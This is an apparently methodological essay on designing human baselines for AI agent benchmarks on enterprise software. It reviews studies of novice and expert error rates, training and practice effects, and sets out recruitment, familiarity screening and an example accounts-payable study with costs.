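A study of resident doctors in Missouri, *How Does Learnability of Primary Care Resident Physicians Increase After Seven Months*, seems to suggest the opposite. Clarke, Belden and Kim (2016) gave 19 short tasks to ten first-year doctors, three months after their initial training in the hospital's record system, and also tested six doctors in their second or third year. The first-year doctors completed 92% of the work without error and the more experienced doctors 90%. About three months later the figures were 98% and 97%.

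These results are compatible with the Danish ones. The Missouri tasks took about 40 seconds each, and the first-year doctors had practised them in training and then used the system at work for three months. The Danish nurses had longer tasks, had barely begun to use their system, and described themselves as novices with computers in general. The Missouri study suggests that people can become reliable at short, practised tasks within three months, but it provides little evidence about unfamiliar or longer tasks.

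In Missouri, the experienced doctors improved just as much as the first-year doctors by the later test, so the improvement does not show that the first-year doctors were catching up. Both groups may have benefited from having done a similar test before, and four of the sixteen doctors did not return. The experienced doctors were slightly faster at the later test, needing 31 seconds and three clicks per task, compared with 40 seconds and seven clicks for the first-year doctors.

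Errors can also become more dangerous without becoming more frequent. *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system* compares children's paper prescriptions with those written in the first 70 days of an electronic system. The overall rate of clinical prescribing errors hardly changed and procedural errors fell by 35%, but errors with the potential to harm a patient rose by 62%. A pass rate would not show this shift because it counts harmless and dangerous failures the same way.

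### Small error rates in long tasks

The calculation for UI-CUBE's 75-step tasks applies to tasks of any length. If mistakes are independent and nobody corrects them, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ, where *p* is the chance of getting one step right.

| Success per step | 15 steps | 75 steps | 150 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 86% | 47% | 22% | 5% |
| 99.5% | 93% | 69% | 47% | 22% |
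| 99.9% | 99% | 93% | 86% | 74% |

An observer would have trouble telling a person who makes one error in 200 steps from one who makes one in 1,000. Their pass rates differ by about six percentage points on a 15-step task, but by 39 points on a 150-step task (47% and 86%). A benchmark with long tasks can therefore show a wide gap between newcomers and experienced workers even if their error rates per step differ little.

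Real work can easily be this long. *Association of Electronic Health Record Use With Physician Fatigue and Efficiency* reports that physicians in a simulated session with a health-record system took about 35 minutes on average, clicked 304 times and visited 85 screens. Only some clicks can ruin the result, though. Opening the wrong menu wastes a second or two, while posting the wrong quantity makes the whole task fail. In the formula, *n* should count only the steps where a mistake would matter, which may be far fewer than the number of clicks.

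The assumption of independence is also doubtful for newcomers, because one misunderstanding can produce many mistakes. Suppose one person in five misreads the unit of quantity and gets ten entries wrong in a 150-step task, while everyone else makes no mistakes. The average success rate per step is 98.7%, so the formula predicts that about 13% of people will pass, when in fact 80% would. When mistakes cluster like this, the formula makes the task look harder than it is.

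### Noticing and correcting mistakes

The formula also leaves out error correction. A person who types 48 instead of 480 can still succeed if they notice and fix the mistake in time.

Much of what people gain from experience may be skill at fixing errors. Prümper, Zapf and colleagues (1992), in *Some surprising differences between novice and expert errors in computerized office work*, observed 174 clerical workers at 12 companies during their normal work. The experts made fewer errors from lack of knowledge but no fewer errors of other kinds, and they spent less time handling errors. The study defined expertise as general computer experience, measured by years of use, number of programs and daily hours, so it is only indirect evidence about familiarity with one application. Spending less time on errors also doesn't prove that the experts corrected more of them.

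A small change to the formula shows how much correction could matter. Let *e* be the chance of an error at each step and *r* the chance that the person notices and repairs it before finishing. The task then succeeds with probability

(1 − *e*(1 − *r*))ⁿ

Suppose a newcomer and a clerk both make an error on 0.5% of steps in a 150-step task. The newcomer passes 55% of the time if they repair 20% of their errors, while the clerk passes 93% of the time if they repair 90%. In this example, the difference in pass rates comes entirely from how often each person repairs an error. The repair rates are invented, and the formula assumes that errors are independent.

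The stock transfer shows why a clerk might correct more errors than a newcomer. The clerk expects to see 480 bottles in transit, so 48 looks wrong at once. The newcomer has no expected figure and may not know which screen shows the quantity in transit. Even if they notice the error, they have to cross both of Norman's gulfs again to cancel the posted entry, and every extra step is another chance to go wrong.

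However, experienced workers don't fix all their errors alone. *Error handling in office work with computers* (Brodbeck, Zapf and colleagues, 1993) reports 1,155 errors among 198 clerical employees in Germany. The employees spent about 10% of their computer time handling errors, although their tasks were mostly routine. They needed support, such as a colleague, an advisory service, a manual or on-screen help, for more than 11% of the errors. If a test removes all such support, some errors that would have been fixed in an office will remain in the final result, and even an experienced clerk may do worse than at work.

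## How much training and repetition change human results

The Danish nurses solved about half of their test tasks at first and 90% after fifteen months of daily use. People who build benchmarks usually have only an afternoon with their participants. *WorkArena++* gives an idea of what participants can do after half an hour of preparation, although they also had other kinds of help.

### Half an hour of training on ServiceNow

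ServiceNow is a web platform that companies use for internal services such as IT support and staff requests. Its forms can be awkward for a newcomer. In *WorkArena*, the earlier benchmark that supplies most of the building blocks for WorkArena++, some forms have 26 fields and hide some of them behind tabs. Changing one field can also make another compulsory. For example, a user who marks a fault as "Resolved" then has to fill in the resolution notes.

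WorkArena++ chains such operations into 341 longer workflows. To set up a new employee, for example, a participant creates a user account, orders a laptop from a catalogue and registers it in the employee's name. Each workflow comes in two versions:

- In the explicit version, a chat message lists the steps. One message tells the participant to open the "Expense Lines" list, filter it for a certain code and delete duplicate entries. It does not explain how to find the list or build a filter.
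- In the ticket version, the message only asks the participant to complete a task. The details are in a ticket, the record through which a company assigns a piece of work, and the rules are in an article in the company's knowledge base, a searchable collection of instructions. The participant has to find the article, apply its rules and close the ticket.

Fifteen unpaid volunteers took part at ServiceNow's Montreal office. They watched a 15-minute recorded talk about the platform's main components, such as lists, forms and dashboards, and then explored the platform on their own for another 15 minutes. Each person attempted up to seven tasks without discussing them with the others. The researchers sampled 49 tasks across five kinds of skill and used both versions of each, for a total of 98 task instances.

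The volunteers passed 46 of 49 tasks (93.9%) both when they were given the steps (explicit tasks) and when they had to look up the procedure (ticket tasks). With only three failures in each version, the study could easily have missed a difference of several percentage points. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 2.1% of the explicit tasks and none of the ticket tasks, but those results are from 2024 and can't be used to judge current agents.

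### Who the volunteers were and what help they had

Seven of the fifteen participants were using the ServiceNow platform for the first time, and only two used it more than a few times a month. Eleven had worked for ServiceNow, a possible source of bias, but people at a software company don't necessarily use its product, and four of the eleven were student researchers whose work did not involve it. All fifteen had university degrees.

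WorkArena++ reports pass rates only for the whole group, but they are high enough to set a lower limit for the first-time users. If each task instance was attempted once, as the published standard errors suggest, the other eight volunteers took at most 56 of the 98 instances, so the seven first-time users took at least 42. Even if all six failures were theirs, the first-time users passed at least 86% of their instances (36 of 42). Earlier experience with ServiceNow therefore can't explain most of the high score.

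The test software may explain more of it. An on-screen panel, which an office worker wouldn't have, continuously checked the task and showed whether it was still incomplete. Volunteers could take as many actions as they needed until the panel showed that they had solved the task, or they could press "Give up". The panel did not explain what was wrong, but seeing "incomplete" still helps someone who doesn't know what a finished task looks like. With the panel, the newcomer in the stock-transfer example, who saw no error message and stopped, would have known to carry on.

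The organisers also stepped in once, after several volunteers had set a ticket to "Closed - Complete" without pressing "Update", the button that saves the change. They told everyone to press it, and nobody made the mistake again. Every ticket task ends with this step, so the score on that version might have been much lower without the announcement. This is also a small piece of evidence about training, because a one-sentence instruction eliminated an error that several well-educated people had made.

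The fifteen-minute talk covered much of what a participant would have to operate, because it described the platform's components and nearly all the tasks combine them. WorkArena++ argues that the talk revealed little, since it didn't show how to solve any task, but a general introduction to SAP of the same length would probably help less in a test on stock transfers.

The researchers noticed that volunteers also became more efficient as they went through the test, probably because they were getting used to the interface. Very little of this can have come from repeating a task, since only three people got the same task twice, and then in the other version and with different data. By the seventh task, a volunteer had considerably more practice than the initial thirty minutes of training.

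### A second attempt at the same task

Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of repetition directly in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*. Their benchmark, BreakingWeb, has seven imitation websites, most of them modelled on consumer services such as Amazon, Gmail and Reddit. Every task exists on both an unmodified site and an altered one, which adds a complication that a competent user can notice and work around. For example, an altered site may display "Saved" when the server has stored nothing, so the user has to check the result and try again.

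People attempted 140 of the benchmark's 519 tasks on both kinds of site. In the cold attempt, they saw the instruction for the first time. The site then reset, and the same person immediately retried the task in a warm attempt, whether or not the cold attempt had succeeded.

| Site | Attempt | Pass rate | Median time (seconds) | Median browser events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | Cold | 76.4% | 75.7 | 37 |
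| Unmodified | Warm | 80.7% | 32.3 | 26.5 |
| Altered | Cold | 66.4% | 82.0 | 47 |
| Altered | Warm | 75.0% | 39.7 | 32 |

On the unmodified sites, the median time fell by 57% on the second attempt, but the number of browser events, such as clicks and keystrokes, fell by 28%, so people also moved faster from one action to the next.

Part of that saving comes from people having already read the instruction, not from knowing the software better. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, indicates how large this part can be. In recordings of people doing tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, reading instructions and working out how to submit an answer often took between a quarter and three quarters of the time.

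The number of tasks people passed on unmodified sites rose from 107 to 113, a much smaller gain than in speed. They failed 27 tasks that they had attempted a minute or two earlier. A second attempt helps someone who now knows where a button is, but someone who misread the instruction and never found out will probably take half the time and make the same mistake.

On the altered sites, the gain was twelve tasks, from 93 to 105. Yin and colleagues suggest that people improved most at recovering from complications. This is plausible, since someone who has caught a false "Saved" message once will look out for it next time. But a gain of twelve tasks is not very different from a gain of six, and different people did the two versions of each task.

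### How much the annotators differed

Only four people, whom Yin and colleagues call the primary annotators, produced these results. Each did 35 tasks on unmodified sites and 35 on altered ones. The table shows how many tasks they passed out of each 35.

| Annotator | Unmodified, cold | Unmodified, warm | Altered, cold | Altered, warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 31 | 30 | 24 | 25 |
| A2 | 29 | 29 | 26 | 25 |
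| A3 | 26 | 28 | 22 | 28 |
| A4 | 21 | 26 | 21 | 27 |

Cold pass rates on unmodified sites range from 60% to nearly 89%, a spread more than six times the average gain from a second attempt. On the second attempt at these sites, A4 gained five tasks, A3 gained two, A2 stayed level and A1 lost one. On the altered sites, A3 and A4 gained six tasks each, while A1 gained one and A2 lost one. Repetition therefore helped A3 and A4 a good deal but A1 and A2 hardly at all, even though A1 and A2 had failed enough tasks on the altered sites to have plenty of room for improvement. Some of the spread may come from the tasks, because the annotators did not all do the same ones.

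Four other people later repeated 35 of the assignments. Their warm attempts had the same pass-or-fail outcome as the original ones in 68.6% of cases. That is only slightly more than the 66% or so expected by chance if both groups passed about 78% of the time and the task made no difference. Outcomes may have depended more on who did the task, or on luck, than on which task it was, but 35 comparisons are too few to be sure.

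Yin and colleagues warn that four annotators are too few to estimate individual differences for each type of complication. They also point out that "cold" only means new to the task, since an annotator may have used the real Gmail for years.

Most cold attempts were on a site the annotator had already used. Each annotator had 70 assignments spread over at most seven sites, so at least 63 of them came after another assignment on the same site. The difference between cold and warm attempts therefore measures almost entirely familiarity with the task. It is weak evidence of how someone would improve in an application they had never opened, which is the situation of a participant in UI-CUBE.

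### Contractors and maintainers

Kwa and colleagues studied the other extreme, where the difference in familiarity amounted to months of work. They took five real issues, such as errors to fix, from one of METR's own code repositories. The staff who maintain the code resolved the issues as part of their job, and outside contractors then tried to do the same. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the people it hires for such timings as skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, so the contractors were experienced but new to this code.

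The researchers split one issue into two, which made six pieces of work, and had times from both groups for four of them.

| Issue | Maintainer (minutes) | Contractor (minutes) | Ratio | Extra minutes | Score for contractor's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 81 | 16.2 | 76 | 1 |
| 8 | 20 | 113 | 5.7 | 93 | 0.25 |
| 9, second part | 5 | 69 | 13.8 | 64 | 1 |
| 11 | 5 | 93 | 18.6 | 88 | 0.75 |

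The paper summarises this as contractors taking 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. The ratios range from 5.7 to 18.6, but they are uncertain. Three of the four maintainer times are exactly five minutes, which suggests rounding. If the maintainer actually took three minutes on the first issue, its ratio would be 27. One contractor also worked on a slightly different version of the issue. The contractor on issue 8 scored 0.25, which means the maintainers would have required changes before accepting the work. That work was therefore unfinished after 113 minutes, and the true ratio is higher than 5.7.

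The extra minutes vary much less than the ratios. Each contractor needed roughly an hour to an hour and a half more than the maintainer, whether the issue was a 5-minute or a 20-minute job. This looks like a fixed amount of time spent getting oriented, and if so, the ratio should shrink as tasks get longer. A commenter in *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that the high multiple comes from applying months of accumulated knowledge to a very short task. For a month-long job, the commenter expects a newcomer to need two months, or perhaps six in a difficult field.

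If contractors took a fixed 80 extra minutes per issue, a contractor would have needed 315 minutes for the one long issue, only 1.3 times the 235 minutes a maintainer spent. METR has no contractor time for that issue, so the prediction is untested.

Another small check by Kwa and colleagues fits the same pattern. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming problems, includes estimates of how long each problem would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code. METR's contractors attempted four problems estimated at under 15 minutes and took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two problems estimated at one to four hours took between two and three hours, as predicted. Unfamiliarity with the code seems to have slowed people mainly on the short problems. However, the comparison covers only six problems and measures actual times against other people's estimates.

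The contractors often lacked application familiarity and some domain knowledge. For example, some did not know the tool DVC, which the repository's code relies on, or had to remind themselves what bootstrapping, a statistical method, does. The maintainers may well have had task familiarity too, from fixing similar faults before. The experiment cannot show which of these saved the most time.

The 80-minute figure can't be applied to an expense system, because writing code in a repository is very different work. But if newcomers to business software also need start-up time that depends little on task length, their times on two- or three-minute tasks mostly measure how long they take to find their way around the software.

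### The power law of practice

Psychologists have studied the effect of repetition on speed since at least the 1920s. Rosenbloom and Newell (1982), in *Learning by Chunking*, give the general rule, known as the power law of practice:

*T* = *B* × *N*<sup>−α</sup>

Here *T* is the time a person needs on attempt number *N*, *B* is the time on the first attempt, and α is a positive number that sets how fast the person improves. Taking logarithms gives log *T* = log *B* − α log *N*, so plotting *T* against *N* with both axes logarithmic gives a straight line.

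Suppose an office assistant needs 10 minutes for the first expense report and α is 0.3, a value chosen for easy arithmetic. Since 10<sup>−0.3</sup> is very close to one half, the time per report halves with every tenfold increase in the number of reports completed. The tenth report takes 5 minutes, the hundredth 2.5 minutes and the thousandth about 1.25 minutes. At forty reports a week, the assistant reaches the tenth report on the second day, the hundredth in the third week and the thousandth after about six months.

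Rosenbloom and Newell explain the curve through chunks, patterns that a person learns to handle as one unit. In their example, an experiment, people saw ten lights and pressed the buttons matching those that were on. Beginners deal with each light separately, but with practice they recognise groups of lights and press several buttons as a single response. Large patterns come up less often than small ones, so each new chunk is useful less often and improvement slows down. It does not stop, and in this experiment it continued over more than 75,000 trials. An assistant who types the date, amount and category of a taxi ride without looking up has probably formed a chunk.

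The power law does not cover work done only on the first attempt, such as reading the instruction and discovering how to do the task, so it gives an impossible prediction when fitted to BreakingWeb's cold and warm times. The fall from 75.7 to 32.3 seconds gives an α of about 1.23, which would put the tenth attempt at four and a half seconds, too fast for anyone to make the more than twenty clicks and keystrokes the task takes. Rosenbloom and Newell gave their computer model a working method from the start and let it learn only to carry out that method faster, but newcomers to enterprise software have to find the method, which is most of the difficulty.

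Researchers also dispute the shape of the curve. *Refining the Law of Practice* compared several mathematical forms across many experiments and found that a delayed exponential fit best in a clear majority. In an exponential curve, each attempt removes the same fraction of the time that practice can still save, and the delay makes improvement start slowly. Averaging many people's results can produce a power curve that describes none of them. But in both forms, large gains eventually give way to small ones.

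In the expense example, a person saves almost four minutes per report between the first attempt and the fifth, but only about fifteen seconds between the thousandth and the two thousandth. A newcomer or trained baseline therefore depends heavily on exactly how much practice people had, and even a single warm-up task matters. The difference between one year of experience and two should matter much less for experienced workers.

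The law concerns time, though, and pass rates can change quite differently. The Danish nurses solved many more tasks after fifteen months but did not become significantly faster. BreakingWeb's annotators became much faster within minutes, with only a small increase in the number of tasks they solved.

### Why the published scores don't isolate training

The trained volunteers in WorkArena++ scored 33 points higher than UI-CUBE's newcomers did on complex tasks, but the software and tasks differed, so the whole gap can't be attributed to training. The WorkArena++ volunteers also had help from the panel and the announcement, while many of UI-CUBE's tasks required writing JSON by hand.

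The nurses' results show that such comparisons are a poor way to judge the effect of training. The nurses solved only about half of their tasks at first, despite 14 to 30 hours of training, because they had harder tasks and a different system. If the three results were compared only by hours of training, half an hour would seem to help enormously, and two or three working days would seem to make people perform worse than no training.

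The evidence within each study is better and supports a few rough estimates. First-time users can pass 86% or more of realistic office tasks when they get a short introduction to the controls used in the test and a signal that shows when a task is finished. Repeating a task of about a minute immediately afterward roughly halves the time it takes. For people who already know the site, one immediate repetition also raises the pass rate by perhaps four to nine percentage points, with large differences between individuals. The effect of training alone is still unknown because everyone in WorkArena++ received the same training.

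### An experiment that would measure the effect

None of these three studies assigned training at random, so they cannot isolate its effect. A suitable experiment would recruit people who understand expense claims but have never used the expense system being tested, and randomly assign them to no training, thirty minutes or a full day. The untrained group could spend thirty minutes on an unrelated program to become equally familiar with the test room and equipment. Everyone would then do the same tasks under the same checker, with no panel to show when they were finished. A difference in pass rates larger than chance would produce could be attributed to the training. Adding a group of experienced workers would show how much of the gap between untrained and experienced workers a day of training closes.

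Repetition needs a slightly different design, because doing a task twice in the same program makes people more familiar with both the task and the program. Varying what people practise separates the two effects. Suppose the test is to claim a taxi fare in program X, and each participant first does one randomly assigned practice task. The pass rates below are invented.

| Practice task | Pass rate on the test |
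|---|---|
| Change bank details in program Y | 60% |
| Claim a taxi fare in program Y | 65% |
| Change bank details in program X | 75% |
| Claim a taxi fare in program X | 85% |

With these figures, having done the task before adds 5 points and having used the program before adds 15. Having done both adds 25, 5 more than the sum of the two. BreakingWeb's cold and warm attempts can't separate these effects, because its annotators always repeated the same task on the same site. A real experiment would also need to swap the programs and tasks around, in case program X is easier.

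Such a study would have to be larger than the existing ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the pass rate from 60% to 80% at the usual significance level, it would need about 80 independent attempts per group. Detecting a rise from 60% to 70% would take about 350 per group. WorkArena++'s entire human study had 98 attempts. At seven tasks per person, 350 attempts would require at least 50 people in each group, and more in practice, because someone who fails one task is more likely to fail the next.

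## Choosing the participants and preparing them

A human baseline usually gives someone a figure to compare with an agent's score before they make a decision. This is a narrower purpose than measuring how much training helps, which takes hundreds of attempts. The first step is to write down the decision, because it determines whom to recruit, how to screen them and whether to train them.

### From the decision to the population

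A useful statement of the decision names an action and the people who do the work now, as in "Decide whether the agent should enter the supplier invoices that our six clerks enter now." No one can tell whom to test from a goal such as "Find out how good the agent is at finance."

| Decision | People to test |
|---|---|
| Whether to keep a task in a benchmark | Anyone who can complete it, even its author |
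| Whether an agent should take over work that clerks do now | Clerks who do that work in the same application |
| Whether to use an agent or a temporary worker in a busy month | People who know the work and have had the training a temporary worker would get |
| Whether an agent copes with a strange program as well as a person does | People who know the work but have never used the program |
| How AI compares with people across many abilities | A representative sample of adults |

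The description of the population should specify people's job, the application, and how recently and how often they have used it. Researchers should write and date this description before the first result comes in, because if they already know that newcomers passed 60% of the tasks and clerks 97%, they can choose the group that gives the comparison they prefer.

Some published human performance figures may not describe any particular group of people. *EntWorld* (2026), a benchmark of 1,756 enterprise tasks, lists human performance as 85% and marks it "estimated", which may mean that nobody took the test. The accompanying text gives human performance as 37.39%, but that is the difference between the 85% estimate and GPT-4.1's score of 47.61%.

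### Why "human level" needs a named population

In the expense-claim example, the agent did better than the newcomers but worse than the office assistant. A claim that an agent is above or below "human level" can't be tested until someone names the reference population.

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, make a similar argument. They object that comparisons with an average "human" mix up the difficulty of the tasks with the choice of people. Researchers often test whoever is easy to get, such as graduate students, collaborators or crowdworkers. As a remedy, Romero and colleagues propose a common scale based on the whole world population:

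*L* = −log<sub>*B*</sub>(*p*)

Here *p* is the share of the world's people who would succeed at a task, and *B* is the base of the scale. With a base of 10, a task that one person in a hundred can do is at level 2, and a task that one in a thousand can do is at level 3. Nobody has tested a sample of the whole world, so the researchers ask a language model to extrapolate from the people who took existing tests.

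Such a scale makes results from different tests comparable, but it wouldn't help the firm with six clerks. Matching an invoice to an order in its finance system might be a level 3 task for the world population but routine for everyone in the accounts office, so an agent could outperform almost everyone in the world at it and still be worse than the staff.

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes a more practical population, a representative sample of adults with an upper secondary education. The sample is broad in order to capture the full range of human ability, but it is limited to this group because real situations call for knowledge that people usually develop by adulthood and through schooling. The framework would then report the percentage of the sample that an AI system outperforms. This is a sensible choice for measuring general intelligence, but the framework explicitly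 does not treat such tests as a substitute for testing a system on the workflows it will handle.

The choice of participants matters less when every group performs about equally well. Newcomers passed 97.9% of UI-CUBE's simple tasks, which leaves experienced workers almost no room to score higher. On harder tasks, researchers can only know whether groups perform similarly by testing more than one.

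### What each group's score means

| Group | What the score estimates | Cost | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| General adults | How people at large do without preparation | Low hourly pay, quick to recruit | They may fail because they don't know the job, the program or both |
| Students | How educated beginners do | Low, and many researchers have them nearby | They may be better with computers than office staff but know less about the work |
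| Benchmark authors | Whether the tasks are possible | Staff time only | They know the answers and what the checker wants |
| Trained annotators | What people can do after a stated course | Hourly pay plus training | Reviewers may remove failures before anyone counts them |
| Experienced workers | How the people who do the job now perform | High hourly pay, slow to recruit | Strict selection can produce a group much better than typical staff |

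Adults from the general population are suitable for testing ordinary judgement. For each of 1,200 scenarios in *GAIN* (2026), a benchmark of workplace decisions, seven crowdworkers chose whether to comply with a rule, deviate from it or escalate the decision. They had to be at least 23 and have work experience, but they needed no particular occupation. Their scores on a task such as posting a stock transfer in SAP would reveal little about how well workers do it as part of their job.

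The OSWorld baseline came from computer science students, who can probably figure out an unfamiliar program faster than most office workers. They are also less likely to know what a purchase order is for. Their scores could therefore overstate or understate how well office staff would do, depending on the task.

A benchmark's authors are the cheapest participants to recruit, but the least suitable for anything except checking feasibility. Twelve experts in the programs designed the tasks for *ProSoftArena* (2026), a benchmark of professional software. If they took the test, they would partly be remembering their own solutions. GAIN avoided this problem by recruiting crowdworkers who had no part in checking the benchmark's quality. *SciPredict* (2026), which tests predictions of scientific experiments, recruited a separate group of experts for its baseline.

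The annotators whom benchmark builders hire to record and label examples may look like a ready-made baseline of trained users. *SCUBA* (Dai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) used trained annotators to work through 300 tasks in Salesforce. Each annotator first learned the basics of Salesforce and the recording tools and had to pass onboarding tests. Before starting a type of task, they read the help article that explained the correct steps. Reviewers checked the recordings, and a different annotator redid any they rejected.

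This process was meant to confirm that the tasks were possible and to produce clean examples for agents. SCUBA gives no human pass rate, and the finished recordings can't be used to estimate one, because the team replaced rejected attempts with better ones. A score calculated from them would be close to 100% no matter how often people had failed.

*UI-Vision* (Nayak, Jian and colleagues, 2025) describes its annotators more fully. The data-labelling company Turing supplied a team of 70, including quality checkers and managers, mostly based in India and Latin America. The annotators were 20 to 35 years old, had degrees in engineering, computer science or related subjects, and had experience in data labelling and interface research. They received training on the benchmark's 83 desktop applications, and the project began with a month-long pilot.

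This group consists of young technical specialists who study interfaces for a living, so their score would describe a rather different population from "people after training". The annotators' working time is also a poor guide to the cost of a baseline, because they spent most of it on other work, such as designing tasks and labelling screenshots. Each task took an average of 60 to 90 minutes from creation to the final quality check, but the recordings average only 37.6 seconds.

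Experienced workers are the most expensive group per hour. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, recruited people from 44 occupations. Candidates needed at least four years' experience, and the average was 14. They had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. They also needed a record of recognition, promotion and management responsibility. An agent that does worse than these accomplished professionals might still match a typical employee.

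Experts estimated that tasks in the public part of GDPval took them 404 minutes on average, and other professionals checked these estimates. At median wages, the average cost was $361 per task, or about $54 an hour, though Patwardhan and colleagues note that such experienced people probably cost more. GDPval is a model for recruiting experienced workers, but it leaves out tasks that need proprietary software, so it provides no figures for their performance in enterprise applications.

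A baseline can also describe the best of several experts instead of a typical one. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had at least two researchers attempt each of eight AI research tasks and used the best attempt as the baseline. This suits a test of whether a model can beat a strong expert. But if two clerks each have an 80% chance of entering an invoice correctly, and their mistakes are independent, at least one succeeds 96% of the time. A firm that gives each invoice to one clerk should compare the agent with the 80% figure. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* calls for a brief justification when the human figure is neither an average nor the same kind of statistic as the AI's.

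### Recruiting and screening

Online platforms make it easy to find people in a given line of work. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) recruited 1,060 workers through Prolific, a site that supplies research participants. Participants had to have a job and use a computer or mobile device for at least a quarter of their work, and the researchers used profiles to match them to industries. The researchers also recruited through LinkedIn and the freelance marketplace Upwork. None of these filters shows whether someone uses a particular finance system, so researchers studying enterprise software have to ask participants which systems they use and then check their answers.

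Qualifications are an imperfect filter too, because a degree shows only what someone once studied. *M2-Verify* (2026), which tests whether scientific claims match their evidence, recruited 92 people through Prolific and calls them domain experts. They had graduate degrees in suitable fields and had each completed about 2,500 earlier Prolific submissions, so they were also experienced research participants. They earned $14 an hour on average, and probably few practising doctors would work for that rate.

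SciPredict went further and matched each expert's specialism to the subfield of the questions. Specialism matters in office work too, because a clerk who sends invoices to customers has a similar job title to one who pays invoices from suppliers, but knows different rules.

A short question about the job can catch many people whose experience doesn't match it. For example, researchers could ask participants what to do when a company orders 12 printers, receives 10, and is billed for 12. Someone who pays invoices for a living should know not to approve the full amount before settling the difference. GAIN also included dummy scenarios with instructions to select a particular answer, to catch people who weren't reading.

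Payment affects how long people keep trying. The contractors in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* earned bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others. METR's researchers later concluded that this scheme had encouraged contractors to guess or give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. The contractors' success rate fell to half on tasks of about 1.5 hours, although METR would pay for up to eight hours per task. The researchers consider the 1.5-hour figure artificially low.

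Paying participants by the hour, with a small bonus for each correct result and none for speed, avoids most of this problem. METR also recorded contractors' screens and excluded attempts that used forbidden AI tools. Any study with remote participants now needs such recordings, since a participant can easily give the task to an agent.

### Measuring familiarity

Asking people how experienced they are isn't enough to sort them into groups. A study should combine three measures:

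- **Self-report.** Separate questions cover the application, the task and the business rules.
- **Hours of use.** The application's own records are best, if the participant and employer agree. Otherwise, people can estimate their hours for each of the last four weeks.
- **A short test.** Participants get ten small jobs in a practice copy of the application, such as opening the list of blocked invoices, with a minute for each. None of these jobs appears in the main test.

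Each measure can be inaccurate when used alone. People overrate or underrate themselves, and a manager may keep the program open all day but use it only to approve payments. The short test covers only ten functions, and someone may pass it because the screens resemble those of another program they already know.

Researchers should define the experience groups before recruiting. They might define a newcomer as someone who has never used the application, and an experienced worker as someone who has used it for at least 40 hours in the last four weeks and also completes eight of the ten jobs. A person with 40 hours who completes only three probably uses only a small part of the application and belongs in neither group.

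### Training people to a known standard

A trained baseline needs a course that another team could repeat. Every participant should get the same lessons and exercises in the same order. WorkArena++ participants had a general half-hour training session. Jaffe and Sherburn instead paid each expert to spend 4 to 16 hours studying the relevant field and writing a short literature review, but gave them only a high-level summary of the problem. The experts could refresh their knowledge without practising the task, although some prepared for up to four times as long as others.

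The lessons can also teach inefficient methods. In SCUBA, an annotator followed a help article's advice to open a menu of applications and search for the "Reports" page, although a "Reports" tab was already visible. An experienced user should therefore try out the training course for a baseline, because they will notice such detours.

Practice tasks must differ from test tasks in more than names and amounts. If the test includes a credit note in a foreign currency, participants can practise a credit note and a foreign-currency invoice, but not a foreign-currency credit note. The simplest safeguard is to divide the tasks before anyone writes the lessons and to give the lessons' author only the practice set.

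The length of the course should be based on a learning curve, a record of how people's times and pass rates change with practice. A small pilot group does practice tasks in blocks of four until they are improving only slowly. The table shows the task times predicted by the power law of practice, assuming the first task takes ten minutes and α is 0.3.

| Practice tasks | Mean time per task (minutes) | Fall from previous block |
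|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 8.0 | – |
| 5–8 | 5.7 | 28% |
| 9–12 | 4.9 | 14% |
| 13–16 | 4.5 | 9% |
| 17–20 | 4.2 | 7% |

If training stops once the time falls by less than 10% and the pass rate no longer rises, the course would have 16 practice tasks and take about an hour and a half. The threshold is arbitrary, since a power curve never becomes flat, so it matters more that researchers choose it in advance and give everyone in the main study the same number of tasks. They should also look at each person's curve, because the average can improve smoothly even if someone hasn't improved at all.

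The rule has to include the pass rate because speed and success can improve separately, as they did for the Danish nurses and BreakingWeb's annotators.

Training ends with a qualification test of new tasks, perhaps five, of which participants must pass four to qualify. Excluding everyone who fails would change the population being measured. If 24 of 30 trainees qualify and pass 85% of the main tasks, and the other six would have passed 40%, the score is 85% without those six and 76% with them. It is better to let everyone take the main test and report both figures, the 76% as a measure of what the course achieves and the 85% as a measure of how people perform once they have reached the required standard.

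### A design for accounts payable

Accounts payable is the part of a firm that checks and pays suppliers' invoices. A clerk enters each invoice in the finance system, compares it with the purchase order and the record of what arrived, and either releases it for payment or sends it to a colleague with a question. Suppose a firm with six clerks wants to know whether an agent could take over this work and how much of the clerks' performance comes from knowing the system.

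The study uses 24 test tasks in three sets of eight, and each participant does one set. It has three groups of 24 people:

- **Newcomers** have handled supplier invoices in another program but have never used this one.
- **Trained participants** come from the same pool as the newcomers. The researchers assign people to the two groups at random to isolate the effect of the training.
- **Experienced workers** have paid invoices in this application for at least a year and meet the limits for recent use. The firm's own six clerks can take part, but the other 18 have to come from firms with the same system.

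Everyone gets the same page of company rules, because clerks from other firms can't know when this firm requires a second approval. Each session lasts two and a half hours, with half an hour for the familiarity test, the rules and the test procedure, and up to 15 minutes for each of the eight tasks. The trained group first has six hours of preparation, with two hours of lessons, three of practice and one for the qualification test. In total, the 72 participants spend 324 hours.

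Each group makes 192 attempts. With a correlation of 0.2 between results from the same person, these provide about as much information as 80 independent attempts. That is roughly enough to detect a difference between success rates of 60% and 80%, but probably not a difference of five percentage points.

The costs below assume hourly pay of $25 for newcomers and trainees and $50 for experienced clerks and research staff. A firm should replace these rates with local ones.

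| Item | Newcomers | Trained | Experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for test sessions (60 hours per group) | $1,500 | $1,500 | $3,000 |
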